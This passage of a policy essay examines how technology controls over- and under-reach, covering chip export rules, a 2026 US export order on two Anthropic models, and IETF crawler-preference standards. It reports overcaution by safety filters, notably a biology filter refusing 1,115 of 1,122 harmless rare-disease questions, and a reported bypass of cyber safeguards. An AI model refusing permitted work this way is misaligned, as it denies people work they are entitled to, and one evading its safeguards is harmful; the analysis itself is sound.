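BIS responded in October 2023 by removing the condition on data transfer and adding limits on a chip's performance per unit of area. The controls now covered the H800, but also the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold to gamers.

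| Nvidia chip | Speed score | Transfer between chips (gigabytes per second) | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (data centres) | about 15,800 | 900 | covered | covered |
| H800 (made for China) | about 15,800 | 400 | not covered | covered |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | about 5,300 | no fast link | not covered | covered, with an exception |
| RTX 4090 D (gaming, made for China) | about 4,700 | no fast link | not covered | not covered |
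| H20 (data centres, made for China) | about 2,370 | 900 | not covered | not covered |

BIS had foreseen the problem with gaming cards and created an exception that let companies ship them to China if they notified the government first and it did not object. Nvidia nevertheless released the slower RTX 4090 D for Chinese customers that December. Chinese workshops also removed the processors from original RTX 4090s and rebuilt them into cards that fit into AI servers. Most buyers still wanted the card for games, so restricting it is a case of low precision, but exempting it would have missed some AI uses.

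The H20's speed score was just under the 2023 rule's lower limit of 2,400 for data-centre chips. The chip was much slower than the H100 at training but had more and faster memory, which matters a great deal when a finished model answers questions. As reasoning models made this kind of computing more important, the speed score became a worse proxy for a chip's usefulness. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and in July it said it would grant such licences. By January 2026 it was willing to consider applications for the H200, whose score is more than six times the H20's.

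These reversals make both errors hard to count, and the technical limit cannot fit its purpose well while the government is undecided about that purpose. If the aim is to keep China's AI industry as far behind as possible, every H20 sold there is a sale the controls should have blocked. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, as some officials wanted, blocking the H20 was a mistake.

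### Why defenders point to physical goods

Supporters of chip controls think the comparison with encryption is misleading because anyone can copy a program for free, while few companies know how to run the factories that make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and since 2019 the Dutch government has withheld the licence ASML would need to ship them to China. Governments can therefore enforce chip controls by monitoring a few suppliers, without having to search every computer.

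The results give this argument some support. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits the chip controls with helping keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but adds that Chinese companies are finding ways to narrow the gap.

Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, is more sceptical, arguing that hardware controls bring limited and possibly short-lived benefits and may be counterproductive overall. Part of her test comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires officials who control emerging technologies to consider whether foreign countries are developing the same technology, how the control would affect American development, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. A ban on chips gives Chinese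 companies a reason to buy from Huawei, whose products might otherwise have struggled against Nvidia's. Smuggling also weakens the case for controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, so neither their supporters nor their critics can prove their case. Chip controls seem likely to miss fewer targets than software controls, because chips are scarce and harder to copy and hide than programs. But scarcity does little to keep the controls from catching legitimate products, such as the gaming card.

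### Model weights and rented computers

Before 2025, the United States had few controls on AI software, and Cremean describes them as narrow. One, from January 2020, covered software for training a neural network to recognise objects in satellite images, but only if the software had several listed features, including a graphical interface. A developer could avoid the control by removing the interface.

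In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published a much larger rule. It limited chip sales to most of the world and, for the first time, controlled the weights of general AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. The control covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve nothing, and any weights that a developer had published. A week later, DeepSeek released the weights of R1 for anyone to download.

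Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries. Companies therefore never had to apply for licences under the weights control, so there is no record of whom it would have wrongly restricted. The government later restricted two Anthropic models through an export order in June 2026.

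A buyer who cannot import a chip may be able to rent time on one in another country. The ordinary rules on shipments do not cover the rental because the chip never moves. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department power over such access. Supporters consider rental an obvious gap because a Chinese company could train a model on the chips it may not buy.

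The main argument against a broad version is its effect on universities. Most cannot afford their own clusters, so they rent computing power, and many of their students and research partners are foreign. A foreign student can now normally run a program on a controlled chip in an American laboratory without a licence, because doing so does not reveal the chip's design. If remote use by certain nationals were controlled, a university might have to check citizenship before giving anyone an account. The exclusion for fundamental research might not help, since it covers research results but not the equipment used to produce them. A small department could respond by refusing accounts to all foreign students.

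This is a prediction, and a rule could avoid much of the harm by exempting small quantities. A student who rents eight chips for a month, each sustaining the 4 × 10^14 operations per second used earlier, performs about 8 × 10^21 operations, or about 1/12,000 of 10^26. The January 2025 rule had such an exemption for purchases. In most countries, orders equivalent to about 1,700 advanced chips or fewer needed no licence, and the White House said this would cover nearly all orders from universities and hospitals. A company could try to split a large training run among many small accounts, so cloud providers would still have to watch for customers acting together.

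### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-owned Global Times, reports that 14 would be prohibited exports and 26 restricted. The prohibited ones include core technologies of large models trained on important sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. These criteria are based on a model's training data and use, with no compute threshold. They may fit the state's concerns well, but an outsider cannot check what data a company used.

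The Chinese commerce ministry's draft rules exclude access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, AsiaOne reports. A Chinese company may therefore sell a model's answers abroad but may need permission to install the model there if it contains restricted technology. One of the ministry's stated aims is to prevent misuse, including by systems that write malicious software autonomously. A foreign criminal could seek such help through a model's website without receiving any controlled technology. The draft is therefore under-inclusive for that risk, although it fits the aim of keeping technical knowledge in China.

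The draft does not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. This exclusion matters because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models. But the word "already" makes it unclear whether the exclusion would apply to new releases. The ministry also promises simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that publishing a new model could require a licence. Bernstein similarly needed permission before he could publish his program. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day the draft appeared, a month before the comment period closed.

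### What the comment files show

Specialists who commented on the 2015 proposal explained why its definition covered defensive tools, a problem officials had not fully understood. The American government then spent two years renegotiating the wording. Public comment is an inexpensive and often very good way to find such errors.

The number of comment letters is a poor measure of the harm a rule does. Most letters come from companies, trade associations, universities and campaign groups that follow the official journals and can pay somebody to write. A student abroad who cannot obtain a program is unlikely to write to the US government. The count can also mislead because a joint letter may represent thousands of people and hundreds of letters may repeat one complaint. The fall from almost 300 comments to 12 probably means that the revision worked, but some researchers may have found the later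 rule too complicated to comment on. Several commenters complained that it was difficult to understand.

Even people who submit comments on export rules rarely supply numbers. BIS estimated that complying with the 2021 rule would cost $2,520 a year. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but nobody supplied data or another figure. Companies can mark sales information as confidential, which keeps some of the most useful evidence out of the public file. BIS counted 980 shipments in 2020 in the existing categories that the rule affected, and 120 of these, worth about $1.9 million, would now need a licence. It had no such data for the newly controlled items, so it extrapolated from general trade statistics.

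Comments also reveal over-inclusion much better than under-inclusion. A company that sells spyware has no reason to point out that a draft misses its product, and the dissidents whose phones the spyware infects mostly live in other countries. Human rights groups point out some of these omissions, but they have fewer staff than the companies.

The 2015 letters predicted that the rule's definition would cripple researchers' work, but the United States never put the rule into force. EU countries had applied the 2013 wording since the end of 2014. Comparing how many flaws European and American researchers reported to foreign companies before and after that date would test the prediction.

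## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

A comparison like that needs a rule that changed for some people and not for others. The US government created one in June 2026, when it put two AI models under export control and removed the control 18 days later. Researchers call this a natural experiment because it wasn't designed as a test, but officials set the dates without regard to what users were doing. That makes it possible to compare the same people before, during and after the control.

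Anthropic released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the number of approved organisations comes from Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

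| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requires a licence before any foreign person gets access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stays off |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the licence requirement |
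| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, but Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations |

### What the letter required and what the shutdown added

News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes the letter of 12 June. Anthropic needed a licence to transfer either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and it faced criminal and civil penalties for not complying. The letter included deemed exports, so it also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

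Anthropic described the order as a ban on access by any "foreign national", a slightly larger group than the letter covers because it includes permanent US residents. A French engineer with a green card, for example, would be banned under the company's description but not under the letter's wording.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic cut everyone off because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Checking account holders' passports would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that companies build models into internal tools, coding software and automated agents, so a request from an American company's account may come from one of its foreign employees.

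The order cut off foreigners, and because nationality was difficult to check, Americans lost access too. Cutting off Americans was over-compliance, but it is hard to call it excessive caution when Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. A month's notice would have given the company time to build an identity check, but it would also have left the models available to the people the government was worried about. The government could instead have exempted some trusted customers from the start. It exempted some for Mythos 5 two weeks later, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption included the foreign employees of approved organisations and of Anthropic.

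Some over-compliance seems to have continued after the order ended. Australian security agencies had received a preview of Mythos two weeks before the ban, and Information Age reported that they had not regained access after the government withdrew the licence requirement. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for international partners. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement, which gave the company a reason to wait for approval it no longer legally needed.

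### Which risk nationality stood for

Lutnick's first letter cited legal powers but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers, one over emerging technologies and the other over items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Officials gave reasons to reporters. In *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official told Axios that another company had claimed to find a way around the safeguards, and that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security, possibly within a few weeks. Semafor also reported concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications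 company.

How well nationality works as a proxy depends on which of these reasons was the real one. If the concern was foreign military intelligence, nationality was somewhat relevant, but the rule treated a British accountant like a Chinese intelligence officer. A list of countries would have been much more precise. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, including China and Russia, and Mayer Brown calls its use against every foreign person worldwide unprecedented. If the concern was criminals using the bypass, nationality was a poor proxy, since Americans commit cybercrime too. If the government wanted time to repair its own systems, access by anyone was a danger, so the shutdown fitted that aim better than the letter did because it also stopped hostile Americans.

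The government may have based the order on nationality mainly because export law allowed it to. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models set up only a voluntary process, and no federal statute let officials block a model's release. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that, without legislation, the government can do little except stretch existing powers such as export controls.

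Officials also skipped the steps that had exposed the faults in the 2015 proposal on intrusion software. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own risk evaluation, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation carries out such assessments. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and anyone who relied on that advice had no warning that it had changed.

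### The dispute over the order

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that recalling every model for this reason would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make safeguards that can never be bypassed. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

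More than 100 security specialists supported the company's main factual claim in an open letter. According to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, they called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the group.

In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), Hoefer, a government relations strategist, distinguishes two grounds for restricting a model. A government can restrict it because it adds to what an adversary could already do, or because it has a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's defence assumes the first approach. Hoefer thinks the second is more reasonable than its critics admit, because the spread of an ability can't be reversed. It is also easier to administer, since officials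 don't need to know what every other model can do, but it could apply to nearly every frontier model.

Anthropic had supplied part of the government's case. It had called an earlier version of Mythos too dangerous for general release, and it still says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Anthropic replies that the reported bypass did not unlock those unusual abilities. But on 12 June officials could not rule out a wider bypass, and Anthropic's statement said that somebody would probably find one eventually.

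That argument supports a pause better than it supports a rule based on nationality. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, wrote on X that he could not understand a government that would sell advanced chips to China and keep its best models from Britain. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether the worrying ability was unique to one developer, whether his department had tested other models by the same standard, and what would lead it to lift the order. An agency that publishes a draft rule would normally have to answer such questions before finalizing it.

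### What the order missed

The order applied only to two named models. Anthropic later tested the behaviour described in the report that had prompted the order, and found that its own older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the security specialists had reached a similar view before it published the tests.

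Throughout the shutdown, foreign customers could keep using Opus 4.8. Kimi's developer publishes its model weights, so no government can withdraw copies people have already downloaded. If the order targeted the behaviour in the report, it had very low recall, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

If the target risk was the full ability of Mythos 5, the order missed less. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises July tests of Kimi K3, a newer and stronger open model, by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged about 20. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards,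 which ordinary users cannot do. The best closed models therefore had a real lead to protect, but an open model could already sometimes carry out a whole attack on a weakly defended network.

On 26 June, at the government's request but without a public order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. This left fewer powerful models unrestricted, but outsiders cannot tell what standard officials applied to OpenAI or Anthropic.

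### What anyone measured

The best measurement of the shutdown's effects is of ordinary programming. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses public GitHub records of pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Anthropic's coding agent can label a pull request with the model that helped write it. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the shutdown and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

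Before the shutdown, 82.3% of the first group's pull requests named Fable 5, and during it 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Hua estimated that the share of pull requests merged (accepted into the project) within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, after adjusting for changes in the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the data are consistent with no effect. The Fable users didn't slow down either, opening 5.0 pull requests a day during the shutdown, compared with 4.8 before the release.

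This measure would miss many kinds of harm. In a sample of these requests, developers merged 95% themselves, so a merge mostly shows that the author was satisfied. About 93% of the Fable users' requests were already being merged before the release, which left little room for a better model to raise the rate. The developers had also had Fable 5 for only three days, too short to build much around it. The study is good evidence that losing a new model does programmers little harm when a close substitute stays available, but it does not measure the effect of losing both.

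If 200 million people could have used Fable 5, in line with Anthropic's "hundreds of millions", and losing it for 18 days cost each of them $1, the total would be $200 million. One serious cyberattack can do more damage than that. The order probably prevented few attacks, because attackers had other models, and this is therefore a stronger objection than the number of harmless people it inconvenienced.

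Some users lost more than others. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that an American company with employees in Canada told a court that Fable 5 was "integral" to its platform. The company was arguing its own case, and the model had been out for only three days, but a small company can suffer badly when part of its product stops working. Woodward and Rogoyski say that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, including those that reached the models through large cloud platforms. They do not estimate the cost.

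There is even less evidence about security work, where the models mattered most. The specialists argued in their open letter that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). That is plausible for Mythos 5, which a small group used for defence, but less clear for Fable 5, whose filters already blocked much security work. Anthropic and its partners could test the claim by comparing how many flaws the partners found and fixed during the shutdown with how many they found and fixed in the weeks before and after.

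It is also unknown whether customers left for other suppliers. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, says European and Asian customers are now looking elsewhere, but gives no figures. Hua's data on model use come from requests that Claude helped write, so they do not show who moved to a competitor. After Fable 5 returned, only 26.9% of its former users' requests named it. Some users may have lost confidence in the model or found the new filter annoying, but Anthropic had also limited subscribers' use of it and began charging extra after 7 July.

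One episode is also not enough to predict what a longer ban would do. From the first evening, Anthropic told customers it was working to restore access, so many had reason to wait. A company that expected a two-year ban would be more likely to rewrite its software for another supplier, and might not switch back.

### The filter that came with the lifting

Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, to block possible help with cyberattacks. It deliberately has them block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic had already made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it acknowledged on 12 June that many users found the safeguards too broad. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure at launch that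 the safeguards passed a request to Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions.

The new classifier blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and in a public post described the increase as slight, but it did not publish a rate. The 99% figure measures recall against only one known technique, and the company gave no figure for precision.

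As a rough calculation from the launch figure, if 4% of sessions triggered the safeguards and one in a thousand was malicious, 39 of every 40 interrupted sessions would be harmless even if the filter caught every malicious one. Under Anthropic's design each mistake usually does little harm, because Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Hua's results suggest that most programmers would hardly notice. On Terminal-Bench, a set of hard technical tasks, one in five Fable 5 runs switched to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal, so people doing difficult work may trigger the filter much more often than the average user.

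A separate filter, for biology, was badly over-inclusive. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions about diagnosing rare diseases, while three other models, including Opus 4.8, refused none. In these tests, run through Anthropic's API, no other model answered the refused questions. Anthropic loosened the filter in August. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the change cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. If the requests no longer passed on were harmless, at most about 15% of what the old filter caught could have been dangerous.

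## Comparing repairs: exemptions, use-based definitions and verified identity

Anthropic could loosen its biology filter by itself because it ran both the model and the filter. A newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of AI training but open to archives needs wording that thousands of crawler operators will interpret the same way. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been trying to write this wording since 2025. The group publishes its drafts, so anyone can compare them to see which tools each change would allow or restrict.

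### Describing the use instead of the crawler

The September 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines three uses of a web page or other file. "AI training" means using the file to modify the learned parameters of a generative model, one that produces text, images or other content. "AI use" means giving the file to such a model as input, for example when a chatbot looks up an article to answer a question. "Search" covers services that mainly select items and direct people to them, with a link to the original. A site can allow or disallow each use, so a newspaper might publish `train-ai=n, search=y` to disallow AI training and allow search.

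That line doesn't ask any crawler to stay away. The Internet Archive could still save the newspaper's pages, and a political scientist could still count the words in them, because neither is training a generative model. Common Crawl could also keep collecting, and whoever trained a model on its copies would be responsible for respecting the preference. The line also covers training by a company such as Google, whose search crawler few sites can realistically block. Among operators who comply, a use-based class can therefore reduce both over-inclusion and under-inclusion, which is close to what Casey and Lemley hoped for when they recommended regulating verbs.

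The definitions also leave out some harmless tools. Training a spam filter doesn't count, because the filter classifies messages rather than generating content. The definition of AI use excludes files that the user supplies directly, so a blind person could upload a document to an assistant and ask for a summary. The group has not settled whether pasting a link counts as supplying the file. A blind person who wants help with a badly built web page would usually paste a link, but so would someone trying to get around a publisher's controls.

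### Six drafts of one rule

| Draft | Uses a site could allow or disallow | Reasons to override a site's preference |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | all automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, AI use, search | accessibility and research, as examples |
| September 2025 | the same, without AI use | eight priorities and four worked examples |
| December 2025 | making foundation models, search | the same eight and four |
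| April 2026 | training models that can generate content, search | one sentence on the public interest |
| August 2026 | training models used to generate content, search | outside the draft's scope |
| September 2026 | AI training, AI use, search | outside the draft's scope |

The early category "automated processing" covered almost any analysis of text or data. Badii (2025), in *AI Preferences Signaling*, warned that an opt-out this broad could affect spam filters and tools that describe websites to visually impaired people. The group dropped the category by December.

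Open Future (2026), a think tank where Keller works, describes two mid-2025 positions on the "AI use" category as irreconcilable. The group removed the category, then restored it a year later in a narrower form.

Search was difficult to handle because search engines themselves use AI. At a meeting in Zürich in October 2025, a search provider's representatives confirmed that ordinary search needs models trained on the pages it indexes. No search engine could therefore have honored a site's request to allow search but disallow training. According to Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026), participants disagreed so much about what "search" meant that they used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder. In the September 2026 draft, allowing search also allows the training that search requires, provided the resulting models are used only in the search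 application. This keeps sites from accidentally dropping out of search results, but they have to trust the search company to keep those models separate.

Cloudflare's engineers had proposed a similar division into search, AI input and AI training in *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals* (Tremante and Romm, 2025). The similarity is some evidence that site owners want to draw these distinctions.

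The definition of training has the same weakness as the definition of search. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a fear of "bait-and-switch", in which a developer trains a model for some harmless purpose and later uses it to generate content. For this reason, participants polled at the meeting strongly favoured a broad definition of training. The September draft is narrower, but it covers any model used, or offered for use, to generate content. That closes the loophole in principle, though a publisher would rarely learn that a company had put an old classifier to a new use.

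### What happened to accessibility and research

The July 2025 draft of *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) gave two examples of people who might override a site's preference: researchers, and people with accessibility needs who want automated captions or summaries. By September the draft listed eight priorities, among them preservation, education and free expression. In April 2026 Keller and Thomson reduced the list to one sentence, which allowed that other considerations, especially the public interest, might take precedence. Since the August draft, reasons for following or ignoring a preference have been outside the document's scope.

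None of this changed what anyone may do, because no draft made a preference binding by itself and recipients always had a choice. The likely effect is on over-compliance. At the April meeting, supporters of the list said it would reassure risk-averse institutions such as libraries and universities. With the list, a university lawyer could have pointed to the word "research" in an international standard, but now the lawyer has only a statement that the decision is the university's.

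Opponents reasonably replied that a group chartered to write technical standards has no authority to grant exceptions resembling licences or to set policy on access. Some also found a later version of the text too closely tied to American ideas of fair use. Listing exceptions can itself do harm, because a cautious reader may treat whatever the list omits as forbidden.

The effect of the deletion depends on local law. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works unless the owner has reserved that right, which must be done in machine-readable form for works online. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may mine them for scientific research even if the owner has objected. An EU university therefore keeps its exemption whatever the IETF writes, but an institution in a country without a clear exception has no similar protection.

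In April 2026 Zehta (2026), in *AIPREF Vocabulary Exclusions*, proposed writing the protected uses into the standard. Zehta works for Creative Commons, the nonprofit known for its open copyright licences. Whatever a site's preference:

- anyone could use its files to detect malicious content
- any end user could use them for translation and for accessibility tools
- organisations that preserve the stated preferences could use them for public archiving
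- cultural heritage institutions and non-profit research or educational organisations could use them for analysis and research

The best feature of this proposal is that it would reduce over-inclusion without requiring blind readers, small archives or anyone else to apply. However, the last exclusion does not cover freelance journalists or independent researchers. The September 2025 draft also mentioned organisations working on behalf of disabled people, but Zehta's wording covers "any end user", which may not include a charity that converts documents in bulk.

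Exclusions for nonprofits can also leave the targeted risk in place. In 2024 a Hamburg court held that the research exception protected LAION, a German nonprofit, when it copied a photographer's picture while compiling a free data set of image links and captions. Stability AI had used LAION's data to train its commercial image generator. Zehta's condition that archives preserve preferences is meant to address this. A company that took articles from an archive would at least receive the newspaper's refusal with them, though it might still ignore the refusal.

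The group did not adopt the exclusions, but it kept some of the accessibility wording in the definition of search. A draft rule had limited search results to verbatim excerpts, which would have ruled out translating them or reading them aloud. At the April meeting, 75% of those polled wanted to remove the word "verbatim", and the current definition explicitly includes translation, transcription and text-to-speech.

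### Why a site cannot check the use

Suppose a university studying election coverage and a company training a chatbot each send a crawler to download the same 10,000 newspaper articles at the same speed. The newspaper's server records identical visits, because the difference lies in what each owner later does with the articles on its own computers. The publisher might find out if the chatbot reproduced an article or if a lawsuit exposed the training data. The EU's required summaries of training data also help, but only with sites that a developer scraped heavily.

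Keller and Thomson state that preferences are not a security mechanism. Badii adds that a preference is available when a crawler collects a page but often gets separated from the content before anyone uses it. The vocabulary's recall therefore depends on whether operators are honest and keep good records, and a publisher can't measure that recall.

Two details of the design also affect the errors. If a site states no preference, the result is "unknown", and the draft does not specify how to treat it, so a company could take it as permission and a cautious university as a refusal. When preferences conflict, the most restrictive one normally applies. If a photographer allows AI training on her pictures but the platform that hosts them disallows it, the platform's preference prevails. Badii objects that this gives a platform control over the work of possibly millions of people.

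### Bots that prove who they are

Sites could instead ask each crawler to prove who runs it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a system in which a bot attaches a digital signature to each request. The operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other under its own domain name. The bot signs with the secret key, and the site uses the published key to check the signature. An impostor that copies the crawler's name fails this check because it doesn't have the secret key.

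Another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on such methods. Its charter, set out in *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers web archivers, link checkers and AI agents as well as crawlers that collect training data.

Server operators have a good case for verified identity. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) explains that an overloaded site usually blocks the internet address the traffic comes from. This also blocks anyone else who uses that address, possibly long afterwards, and they get no explanation or advice on how to regain access. Small crawlers suffer most, because they often rent addresses from cloud companies and lose their reputation whenever an address changes. The End of Term Archive saves US government websites as presidential terms end, and Badii reports that anti-bot defences inadvertently blocked its 2024 crawl from some of those sites. If such an archive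 signed its requests, sites that wanted to admit it could recognise it reliably.

Signatures can therefore reduce over-inclusion for crawlers whose operators choose to identify them, but they do much less to reduce under-inclusion. They expose impostors, but the charter excludes methods for telling unsigned bots from people, so a scraper disguised as a browser is as hard to detect as before. A signature also shows who operates a crawler, but not what the crawler is for. The charter excludes any vocabulary for bots' intentions, and the preferences group leaves enforcement to others, so neither group's work connects a crawler's identity to a promise about use.

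EFF accepts that aggressive bots strain websites but objects that reliable identification makes it easier to block anyone, including competitors and dissidents. If sites admitted only approved bots, they could charge for approval, which would exclude researchers, archivists and startups that can't pay. Nottingham also notes the worry that signing could become compulsory in practice, though he adds that some bots are more powerful than the sites they visit. He points out that a site can limit excessive traffic without knowing who sent it. Load, the operators' strongest complaint, therefore doesn't by itself justify identifying anyone.

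EFF's other objection is that some research depends on disguise. In EFF's *“Stealth Crawlers” Are Not a Threat to the Open Web* (2026), Noble describes how The Markup, a non-profit news site, investigated whether Amazon favoured its own brands in search results. Its crawlers identified themselves as ordinary Firefox browsers to see what shoppers saw. Nottingham confirms that some sites want to show bots different content, for instance by hiding prices. If the investigator's crawler were signed, such a site could show it a different page from the one shoppers see.

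### Proof without a name

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a scheme to answer part of EFF's objection. A bot's operator registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether the operator meets a published policy, which might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100. If so, the anchor issues an endorsement. When the bot visits a site, it uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds an endorsement from that anchor without revealing anything else. The site, or a service working for it, then issues a credential with a usage limit. The site can cut off a bot that exceeds the limit without learning which bot it was.

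| | Signed requests | Anonymous credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Can the site limit one bot's traffic? | Yes | Yes |
| Can it refuse one particular operator? | Yes | No |
| Can it check whether a particular bot obeyed robots.txt? | Yes | No |
| Can it show bots different pages from people? | Yes | Yes |

The second row addresses EFF's worry about sites that single out critics, and the last row shows that The Markup would still need its disguise. The plan also doesn't remove the payment problem, because anchors may charge and sites choose which anchors to accept.

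A flat fee would also be a weak barrier to large companies. If an endorsement costs $100 and lets a bot read 10,000 pages a day on each site, a student who needs 5,000 pages pays $100. A company that wants a million pages from a site in one day needs 100 endorsements, costing $10,000, but it can use the same 100 at every other site that accepts the anchor. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that cheap registration would let one bot obtain several credentials. They describe the design as an early draft that has not had much security analysis.

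The IETF has not chosen between the two approaches. Its Web Bot Auth working group planned to send its main standards for approval in April 2026, but the group's July agenda still gave each proposal 40 minutes (IETF, 2026).

### Compulsory identification in New York

New York legislators have moved faster, passing the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act in June 2026. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in mid-October, according to Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026) in *Web Scraping Digest*. It requires crawlers on news sites to name their software and the company behind it, and to disclose every possible use of the content. Operators face penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation if an undisclosed crawler burdens a site or causes it economic harm. According to the News/Media Alliance's *First in the Nation Legislation*, publishers support the bill because millions of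 bot visits a day often overwhelm local newspapers and broadcasters.

The bill defines a crawler as any software that accesses a website, which, read literally, includes an ordinary browser. It has no express exemption for non-profits. An archive that identifies itself might still fail the disclosure test, because it can't list everything its readers will do with a saved page. Someone using an anonymous credential would also fail, since the bill requires a company's name.

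The bill is narrower than this suggests because it requires harm. A student who slowly copies a few hundred articles probably burdens nobody, although "economic harm" is vague enough that a university might worry. EFF's best examples concern Amazon, which the bill would not protect because it isn't a news source. Martinez and colleagues describe a similar federal bill, H.R. 9915, as broader.

The Internet Archive (2026) asked the governor in August to veto the bill, while acknowledging that anonymous AI bots strain its servers. If the bill becomes law, legislators could add an exemption for archives and researchers, but they would have to decide who qualifies and who checks eligibility.

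### Who applies, who decides and who gives up

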